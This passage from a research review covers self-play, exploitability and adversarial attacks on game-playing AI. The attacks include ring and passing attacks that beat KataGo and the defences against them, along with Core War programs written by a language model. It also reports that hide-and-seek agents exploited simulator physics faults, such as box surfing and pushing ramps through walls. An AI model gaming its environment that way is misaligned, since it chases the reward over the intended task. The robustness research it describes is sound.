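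Exploiters made a clearer difference in a much smaller game. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), agents share a resource that a selfish player can try to take for itself. Exploitability was 1.90–2.24 after training against a fixed selfish opponent, and 1.20–1.51 after training against a growing pool of learned exploiters. It would be 6 with no protection. The fixed opponent is a weak comparison because it never adapts. Still, the result shows that exploiters can help without human data when a game is simple enough for them to find the important attacks.

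Variety can also come from opponents that don't learn. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that race against their own past versions 75% of the time and against 20 fixed opponents the rest of the time. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared two training set-ups for a card game that differed only in whether agents kept playing fixed opponents. The agents that kept playing them did better against all four outside opponents, two of which were language models, and ranked first among all the set-ups tested. However, they finished near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. Results within a league can therefore be a poor predictor of how its agents will do against outside opponents.

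## Large self-play systems trained without exploiters

AlphaStar's league guarded against forgetting and hidden weaknesses, but it needed a lot of computing power. Several later systems have beaten the best human players without a league. In most of them, a single agent plays only against its current self, and a penalty in the learning rule keeps it from cycling through the same strategies.

### Why gradual learning circles the equilibrium

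Repeated best response jumps from one pure strategy to another. A neural network instead shifts probability gradually towards actions that do better than average. The simplest model of this is the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. If an action has probability π and expected payoff Q, and the whole mixture averages V, the action's probability changes at the rate

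π × (Q − V)

Suppose two players start rock-paper-scissors with the same mixture and both follow this rule. They play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, so rock earns s − p, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. V is zero, so these payoffs are also the proportional growth rates of the three probabilities. They add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. If the players start by throwing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the product is 1/32. At the equilibrium it is 1/27, so they never reach the equilibrium. They circle it forever on the curve of mixtures whose product is 1/32.

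Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that a large family of learning rules, including the replicator equation, can keep cycling in zero-sum games. These rules favour actions with a high total payoff so far, but include a smoothing term that keeps some randomness. If the game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called recurrence.

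The proof uses the fact that a quantity like r × p × s stays constant, which confines the path. The motion also preserves volume in suitable coordinates, so a region of starting points can't shrink to a single point. Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that these rules can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. Games with hidden information rarely meet this condition, because good players have to vary their play.

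As in fictitious play, the average of all past mixtures approaches equilibrium. But *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) points out that neural networks are hard to average over time, so it is much more convenient if the latest network is itself a good player. Real training also moves in steps rather than continuously, which turns the circle into an outward spiral, as in the disc game.

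### Turning the circle into an inward spiral

The remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from a fixed reference policy, such as choosing every action equally often. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a rule of this kind called magnetic mirror descent. At each step, the new probability of an action is proportional to

[π × ρ^(αη) × e^(ηq)]^(1/(1+αη))

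Here π is the action's current probability, ρ is its probability under the reference policy, q is its expected payoff, η is the step size and α is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty (α = 0), the rule multiplies each probability by e^(ηq) and rescales them to add up to 1, which is a stepwise version of the replicator equation. The penalty also pulls the mixture part of the way towards the reference policy.

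The table shows a rock-paper-scissors player learning against a copy of itself. The reference mixture is one third each of rock, paper and scissors, and the step size is 1. Mixtures are given as percentages in that order.

| Step | Mixture without penalty | Exploitability | Mixture with penalty (α = 1) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.25 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 49 / 32 / 19 | 0.30 | 41 / 33 / 26 | 0.16 |
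| 2 | 43 / 42 / 16 | 0.27 | 36 / 36 / 28 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 21 / 61 / 18 | 0.40 | 32 / 35 / 32 | 0.03 |

Both players shift from rock towards paper. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance from it by about 1.15 without the penalty and about 0.58 with it. Sokota and colleagues proved that the penalised rule converges exponentially fast in two-player zero-sum games if the steps are small enough compared with the penalty.

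Learning with the penalty converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which is a compromise between good play and the reference strategy. In rock-paper-scissors this matches the original game's equilibrium, because the reference is that equilibrium. In most games nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, so it can't be used as the reference, and the penalty introduces an error. One way to remove the error is to weaken the penalty as training goes on. Another is to let learning settle, make the result the new reference and repeat, which Perolat and colleagues proved can reach the true equilibrium.

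Matching pennies shows how quickly the second approach can work. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, start with a very bad reference, with both players showing heads 99.9% of the time. With a penalty strength of 0.2, learning settles with one player showing heads 90% of the time and the other 26%. With those probabilities as the new reference, the same calculation gives 47% and 39%, and a third round gives 48% and 50%.

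### DeepNash

DeepMind's DeepNash learned the board game Stratego using a method called regularised Nash dynamics. In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces of various ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank is hidden from the opponent until the piece fights. The game has about 10^535 possible states and 10^66 possible pairs of starting arrangements.

DeepNash learned without human games and played without searching ahead. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's all-time ranking. Perolat and colleagues did not train it to minimise exploitability directly, because estimating a best response throughout training would have taken too much computation. The argument that it was close to equilibrium therefore rests on the theory of the learning rule and on DeepNash's results.

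DeepNash's Gravon results were weaker evidence than they appeared. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, note that most strong players had left the site by the time DeepNash played there. The remaining players did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, where people could play against DeepNash, it won 19 games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

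### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues went on to build Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human Stratego players. Their account appeared in *Nature* in 2026. One network arranges the pieces, another moves them, and both learn only from games against themselves. The reference policy for moves is to pick a movable piece at random and move it at random. It stays fixed while the penalty weakens. In training round t, the penalty's strength is

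0.05 / t^0.3

so it falls from 0.05 in the first round to about 0.006 in the thousandth and 0.002 by the end. The updates to the network also get smaller. Weakening the penalty too slowly held back the agent's play. Weakening it too quickly gave fast early gains, but the agent lost the variety it needed to keep learning and often became easy to exploit.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play games** | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
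| **Estimated training cost at 2025 prices** | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| **Search during play** | No | Yes |
| **Record at world championship demonstrations** | 19 wins, 9 losses | 38 wins, 2 losses |

Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces from a third network, trained on self-play games to predict them. It then plays out 1,000 continuations of 40 moves, with the move network choosing for both sides, and averages the predicted results for each candidate move. It uses these averages to apply one more penalised update to its policy for the current position, then picks a move from the updated policy.

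This search added about 120 Elo points. It penalizes departures from the move network's own choices, and when Sokota and colleagues removed that penalty, Ataraxos became about 360 points weaker than the network playing without any search. They explain that the search then exploited quirks of its simulated opponent, the move network, which other opponents don't share. Lanctot and colleagues' laser tag agents similarly overfitted to their training partners.

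The main test was a 20-game match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. The match lasted three weeks to give Niemeijer time to prepare between games. He knew Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee.

### What a 20-game match cannot show

These conditions made the match a much better test of exploitability than DeepNash's anonymous games. But the match shows only that one expert did not find a reliable way to win in 20 games. A weakness that came up by chance in 5% of games would have a 36% chance of not appearing in a match of that length. A weakness exposed only by moves no sensible person would try might never come up, and attackers have found such weaknesses in the superhuman Go program KataGo.

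Niemeijer had more opportunity to practice in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, but he still lost more games than he won. He first played 50 games against the Barrage network without search. The network won 26, lost 21 and drew 3. He then played 50 games against the version with search, which used the same starting arrangements and had a similar style. It won 31, lost 14 and drew 5.

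Sokota and colleagues also played 22 saved versions of the Stratego network against each other. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, which is evidence against a cycle among them. But versions from a single run may share a weakness that these matches might not reveal. None of these tests used an opponent trained solely to beat the frozen agent, so they give no estimate of exploitability.

### Training attackers against a Liar's Poker agent

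In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) did train such opponents for a smaller game. In their main version of Liar's Poker, three players each hold three digits between 1 and 3. They take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands, and each bid must be higher than the last. When the others challenge the final bid, the bidder wins one unit from each if the bid was correct and pays each one unit if not. The agent, Solly, learned by self-play with DeepNash's method.

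Dewey and colleagues froze Solly at various points in its training and trained new attackers against each frozen version for a million steps. They trained a separate attacker for each of the three seats, with copies of the frozen Solly in the other two. The attackers won about 1.0 unit a round from a version trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 from later versions. An attacker no better than Solly would average zero, and the highest possible average is 2.

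Self-play therefore made Solly harder to exploit, at least for this kind of attacker. The decline could still overstate the improvement if a million steps were enough to find early weaknesses but not later, subtler ones. Attackers with larger networks did no better, so network size probably wasn't the limit, but a better training method might still have helped. The theory is little help here because it doesn't guarantee that the method converges with three players.

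The attackers also revealed more than matches against people did. In a two-player version, an attacker won 56% of 1,000 hands, clearly more than chance would explain if the players were evenly matched. Expert human players won 52 of 100, which chance could easily explain.

### Measuring exploitability exactly

A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a strategy is, so in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) used games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. The games were a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations from the players' point of view, far more than Leduc poker, but a computer can still find an exact best response in under two minutes.

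Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning methods. Three were policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that turn out better than expected, including magnetic mirror descent and PPO, a standard method for training a single agent. The other four were PSRO, neural fictitious self-play, DeepNash's method and ESCHER, which is based on minimising regret. They tried 50 settings for each method in each game, then ran the best five again with ten new random seeds. This took 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

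The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equally good. Neural fictitious self-play and DeepNash's method matched them in a few cases. PSRO did poorly in most of the games. It sometimes found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex, but often failed with the same settings and a different seed. Direct matches between the trained agents produced a similar ranking of the methods.

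All three policy-gradient methods included a reward for randomness, which acts much like a penalty for departing from a uniform reference policy, so these results don't show that unpenalised self-play works. The reward was larger than researchers normally use for single agents. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found PPO weak in such games partly because they used too small a reward for randomness.

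The comparison also puts PSRO at a disadvantage because it has to divide its 10 million steps among many separate best responses, and preliminary experiments suggested that every method would have kept improving with more training. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original version of PSRO, and later versions such as Global PSRO might have done much better. Still, the study shows that a population isn't necessary for low exploitability in games of this size.

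### Real-time games

Generals.io is closer to StarCraft. Two players expand their armies across a grid, see only the area near their own territory and try to capture each other's general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent with PPO for seven days on four GPUs. The agent used no human games and played only against its current self. It learned from wins and losses, with an added reward for randomness.

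The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the game's public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first record is good evidence against a simple exploit, since a player who found one could have used it for much of the 256-game series. However, the totals don't show whether that player improved over time, and Straka and colleagues did not train an attacker.

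Straka and colleagues did use one form of memory that took little compute. The version that played in public was a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training rounds. After early training, it beat the latest network in every comparison, by 65 Elo points on average. They suggest that the average retains counter-strategies to opponents the latest network no longer meets. It may also just smooth out abrupt changes between updates, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

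Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, so this result doesn't show that AlphaStar could have done without its league. OpenAI Five, an earlier system for a game about as difficult as StarCraft II, had no exploiters. It controlled a team of five in Dota 2, where two teams fight to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. OpenAI included the older versions to prevent forgetting, which it called "strategy collapse".

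OpenAI Five gave each past version of the agent a score that determined how often the agent played against it, and lowered that score whenever the agent won. Old versions soon dropped out of training while the agent improved quickly, and the agent faced a wider range of them when progress slowed. OpenAI Five also relied on detailed, hand-written rewards, so its success can't be credited to the choice of opponents alone.

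In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players still found exploits. This is compatible with the high win rate because most public opponents had never discovered an exploit, so their games are little evidence of how well a team that knew one could do.

### Hide-and-seek

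Competition can also uncover faults in the game itself. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, two teams of simulated agents shared an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. Nobody rewarded the agents for using objects. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, identified six phases, each of which put pressure on the other team to adapt:

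| Phase | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase hiders, who run away |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb over the walls |
| 4 | Hiders secure the ramps before the seekers can use them |
| 5 | Seekers climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the shelter |
| 6 | Hiders secure the boxes as well |

Shelters and ramps would work in a real room, but surfing depended on the simulator, which let an agent standing on a box propel itself across the floor and take the box along. Training reinforced both kinds of strategy because it rewarded only winning. The final phase, in which the hiders secured every box, is harder to classify. This was a sensible precaution in the simulated room, but the hiders needed it only because of a fault in the physics.

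The hiders could defend themselves against surfing, but in other versions of the experiment the hiders found a way to push the ramps through the walls and out of the arena, and the seekers could not bring them back. Further competition could not correct this fault, so someone had to change the simulator.

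## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Researchers have tested Go programs in the same way as the Liar's Poker agent, by training an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of the program, called the victim. The victim can't adapt, unlike AlphaStar's main agents, which kept learning from their losses to exploiters. The adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the two sides play black and white equally often, the value of the game is 0. The victim's exploitability is then at least 2w − 1, where w is the share of games the adversary wins. A win rate of 97% gives a lower bound of 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

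A high win rate doesn't prove that the victim has a specific weakness, because the adversary may be the better player. Researchers therefore also record how much computation the adversary needed and how it does against other opponents. If it loses to players the victim beats easily, it must be exploiting something peculiar to the victim.

### From simulated robots to AlphaZero

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete through self-play. Their adversary could influence the victim only by moving its own robot. In games like these, an adversary can often win just by provoking small changes in the victim's movements. But the victims played worse than people would, so their vulnerability might have been due to a lack of skill.

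Timbers and colleagues attacked a much stronger victim, a replica of AlphaZero that played Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that this attack won 90% of games when the replica played without searching ahead, and 65% when it searched with 800 visits per move, where each visit examines one position. They estimate that with 800 visits the replica was at least as good as a top-200 professional, and perhaps superhuman.

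### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked David Wu's KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by self-play, using a neural network that proposes moves and estimates who is winning. Without any search, it plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. With a search of 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any human.

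The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal weights. Their adversary used a similar but much smaller network and the same training method, with two changes:

- The adversary played every game against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than to copy it.
- When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary self-play program uses its own network for both sides.

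These predictions left out KataGo's search. The attackers also tried simulating that search in full, but this multiplied the computation the adversary needed by the number of visits KataGo used.

The adversary's network started out random, so it would have lost nearly every game against the latest KataGo and learned little. Wang and colleagues avoided this disengagement by first training it against an early version of KataGo and switching to a harder opponent whenever its win rate passed a threshold. KataGo's training method also trains a network to predict which player will end up with each point on the board, so the adversary could learn even from lost games.

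### The passing trick

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and whoever controls more of the board wins. The first adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary won by passing too.

Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were lost and removed them before scoring. Under the computer rules used here, the stones stayed on the board unless captured. KataGo could have captured them but passed too early, so it got no points for the empty territory around them.

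KataGo lost under rules it had learned and was set to follow. In response to the possible objection that it lost only because of a scoring convention, Wang and colleagues point out that it had trained under several sets of rules, that those used in the attack were the most common, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play.

The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, although its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with just eight visits per move, but was 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search in full. When Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

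### A ring of stones

With that rule in place, Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary. It found a different weakness, which involves capturing stones. A player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attack goes roughly as follows:

1. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside.
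4. KataGo fails to defend the ring, and the adversary captures all of it.

A human amateur would make the ring safe by first capturing the small group inside it. KataGo's network instead evaluates the ring as already safe. In typical games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, and often collapsed only one move before the ring was captured.

Wang and colleagues call this a cyclic attack because the stones form a cycle on the board. That cycle is unrelated to a nontransitive cycle among strategies, so "ring attack" is a clearer name.

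The ring attack also worked when they removed the rule against early passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure is uncertain, because 50 games are consistent with a true win rate of about 58% to 83%. Still, ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Search probably helps so little because it relies on the same mistaken evaluations until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

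The adversary's training took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100, a data-centre chip). Wang and colleagues estimated this as 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and a later estimate of KataGo's training computation lowers the share to 10%.

### Strong against KataGo, weak against people

Despite these results, the adversary is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how Tony Wang, a researcher on the project and a Go novice, beat it convincingly. The researchers acknowledged that the test was flawed because the adversary used KataGo's network to predict a human's moves. But they doubted that better predictions would have changed the result, because the attack worked poorly even against some other versions of KataGo. Novices also beat the adversary when it played on a public Go server.

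The results form a nontransitive cycle. KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

The attack can also beat other programs. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had not trained against. People adapted the attack more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several of the best Go programs.

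Go players had trained with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. KataGo's superhuman record and years of public use had therefore not revealed a flaw that an amateur could have avoided.

### Adding examples to KataGo's training

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

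In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated this test after Wu had added more positions. The original adversary's win rate was 0%, but further training raised it to 92% and used only 8% as much computation as KataGo's defensive training. Extra search gave KataGo some protection. The retrained adversary won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

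Another attack, the "gift attack", involves no ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and then needs to capture one stone back. The rules forbid this recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids. The gift attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although that network is superhuman with as few as 64. The attack did much worse when KataGo searched more.

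### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on people to supply examples. Tseng and colleagues automated the process by alternating between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. In each defensive stage, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

After nine rounds, the defended network beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, and the final adversary could beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. Neither side was forgetting how to beat old opponents, so they were not simply cycling through the same attacks and defenses. The adversary kept finding new variations on the ring, which differed mainly in the size and shape of the group inside. People found these differences minor and could handle all of them, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

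Tseng and colleagues tested the defended network against a new adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds. They started it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. It found another ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defended network's training computation.

The defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the undefended network that Tseng and colleagues started from won 66% of its games against the defended one. This creates another nontransitive cycle, in which the undefended network beats the defended one, the defended one beats the original adversary, and the original adversary beats the undefended network.

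### Replacing the network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to ring attacks probably all used convolutional networks. These networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so they might have trouble recognising that distant stones form one large ring. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision-transformer Go program from scratch, and it reached roughly the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

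The original adversary, which had never played against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Changing the type of network therefore did not remove the weakness.

A network that alternated between convolutional and transformer layers resisted a fixed attack better than a purely convolutional one. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues had both networks play the original adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, for a total of 720 games. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network 70% of the time and against the mixed one 24% of the time. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and retrained adversaries defeated the other defences.

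### Where the defences raised the cost

Tseng and colleagues define a program's training-compute robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats it a given share of the time while using no more computation per move. An experiment can establish only an upper limit, because another attack might need less training. For an adversary that wins half its games, that limit is at most the computation used to train the program itself, because an identical program would win half the time.

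The table shows the main results. The computation figures include the training of any earlier adversary that the attackers started from.

| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's training as a share of the victim's | Win rate (victim's visits per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10% | 97% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
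| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary from the nine rounds | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | New ring attack | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

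The defense helped most clearly when the victim searched a lot. The new attack on the nine-round network almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. The undefended KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits. The final adversary from the nine rounds did better at high visit counts, but it and its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days to train, over three times as many as the original adversary.

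At low search, the nine-round defence did not increase the compute needed to train a successful adversary. The new adversary reached a 60% win rate at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat undefended KataGo. KataGo also did not become steadily harder to beat as Wu added more positions. The adversaries' win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%, but these figures come from different adversaries, so they don't show that the later networks were weaker.

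The vision transformer's 467%, by contrast, overstates the compute needed to attack it. That program had only 563 GPU-days of training, and most of the adversary's total went into the original attack on KataGo. Retraining the adversary took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's training, which is still a much larger share than any of the attacks on KataGo required.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might become fully robust if it could train against enough different attacks, which would require a way to find them with much less computation.

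### Why networks misjudge rings

Since changing the type of network hadn't solved the problem, Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself encounters a narrow range of positions, and if both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither is likely to attack one. They suggested that training with policy-space response oracles or DeepNash's method might uncover the ring attack and remove the weakness, but they tested neither.

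Self-play can't be the whole explanation. Ju and colleagues trained their Go networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional network still misjudged rings. Human games presumably contain few rings too, so the cause may be a lack of examples rather than self-play itself.

Wu gives a similar explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones is normally safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is normally false and won't protect the group. This shortcut fails when the group forms a loop, because two apparently false eyes can then keep it alive. Wu thinks networks learn shortcuts that work for ordinary groups and apply them to loops, which are too rare in training to correct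 the mistake. The shortcut also misleads people at first, but they usually understand the exception after a few examples.

### Do the attacks refute the spinning top?

According to the spinning-top hypothesis, games like Go contain fewer cycles among very strong strategies than among average ones. Wang and colleagues argue that their results contradict this hypothesis, because it implies that matches involving a superhuman program should be mostly transitive.

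The attacks do rule out a strict version of the hypothesis, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. KataGo can't be in a higher layer than the adversary that beats it, the adversary can't be above the amateurs who beat it, and the amateurs can't be above KataGo, which beats them. So all three must share a layer, which would have to include both amateur and superhuman play.

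Nash clustering, the looser version, allows some upsets. In the table below, +1 means that the row player nearly always wins:

| | KataGo | Professional | Amateur | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo** | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Professional** | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Amateur** | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Adversary** | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Without the adversary, KataGo, the professional and the amateur each form their own cluster, in that order. Adding the adversary creates a cycle among KataGo, the professional and the adversary. These three form the top cluster because the equilibrium is to play each of them a third of the time. The amateur loses to this mixture on average and forms the second cluster.

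The hypothesis could be defended as a claim about strategies sampled in some ordinary way, which would exclude an adversary that took 2,223 GPU-days to find. The original evidence fits this reading, since for Go it consisted of simple search programs on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards. This reading may also explain why strong players' results usually look transitive. But it makes the hypothesis much less reassuring, because an attacker doesn't choose strategies at random. The guarantee that a varied population will keep improving also depends on the population covering the relevant strategies, and ordinary self-play had left out the adversary's strategy.

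Another possible reply is that KataGo is still far from perfect play, so it may not be near the narrow top of the shape. A perfect player added to the table would be alone in the top cluster, and the cycle would move down to the second. The ring attacks show that KataGo makes enormous mistakes in some positions. However, a perfect player has no exploitable weakness by definition. If only nearly perfect players count as the top, the hypothesis has little bearing on the superhuman programs that people can build.

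Results against people can't show how close KataGo is to perfect play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The head start was worth about 18 points, so even a perfect player could have lost to someone who made few enough mistakes. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting territory, which is ordinary good play rather than an exploit.

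### KataGo since May 2024

Wu has continued to improve KataGo's handling of rings. In the Go Magic interview (undated, but seemingly from 2024 or 2025), Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But Wu still considered the underlying problem unsolved. Even with many more examples, an unusual combination of a large ring and several groups threatening to capture each other can mislead the network, and there are far too many such combinations to cover.

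KataGo's public training log records a larger type of network in May 2024 and new, very strong models in March and April 2026. Later in 2026, KataGo released networks based on transformers. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, these networks misread complicated fights less often. AI Sensei sells Go analysis, and its announcement gives no results against ring attacks. Experiments by Tseng and colleagues and by Ju and colleagues suggest that transformers could make a fixed attack less effective without stopping a retrained one.

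No published attack appears to have been trained against a KataGo network released after May 2024, so it is unclear whether the newer networks are more robust. Their ratings don't show this either, because they come only from games between KataGo networks. The project uses a variety of networks for these games "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but all of them may misjudge the same ring-shaped groups.

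## Language models that write competing programs

Training new opponents by reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, as it did for the attacks on KataGo. A language model can instead write a complete opponent in one step. Researchers give the model an existing program, ask for a better one, and use matches to decide which programs to keep. The model's weights stay the same, unlike in self-play that trains the model itself.

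Evolutionary algorithms can change programs at random, but most random changes break the code. A language model's edits are more likely to run, and a single edit can replace a whole strategy. The finished program plays without the model, and researchers can read its code to see how it works.

### Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, January 2026) applied this design to Core War, a programming game from 1984. Competing programs share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the simulator runs one instruction from each program in turn. Code and data share the same memory, so programs can overwrite each other. A process stops when it reaches an instruction called DAT, and a program is eliminated once all its processes have stopped. Some programs scatter DATs through the memory, some locate an opponent before attacking, and some keep copying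 themselves.

Digital Red Queen starts with one program and adds a new champion each round. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, writes and edits the candidates. Each candidate runs in the same memory as the earlier champions, and at every step the surviving programs split a fixed number of points. In a two-program match worth 2 points in total, a program that destroys its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5.

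The aim is for each new champion to beat all the earlier ones, but the method doesn't require this. A candidate can score well by staying alive while the others destroy each other. The best candidate always becomes the next champion, so the method can't stall as a dominance tournament can.

Within each round, a search method called MAP-Elites keeps the candidates varied. It sorts them into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best program in each cell. The search picks a stored program at random, has the model change it, and stores the result if it outscores the program in the matching cell. A weak program of an unusual kind can therefore stay in the grid long enough for later edits to improve it. When Kumar and colleagues used a single cell for all candidates, scores fell, especially in later rounds.

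### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written programs. Programs that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% of the human programs on average. After 1,000 steps of search per opponent, the evolved programs together beat or tied with 283 of the 294, but each one alone beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average. Nearly every human program had a weakness that a short search could find, but an attack on one program usually failed against the others.

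They then ran the full method 96 times, starting from a different human-written program each time, and varied how many recent champions each candidate faced. They measured a champion's generality as the share of 317 human-written programs that it beat or tied. Generality rose over the rounds for every number of recent champions tested, even when candidates faced only the latest one.

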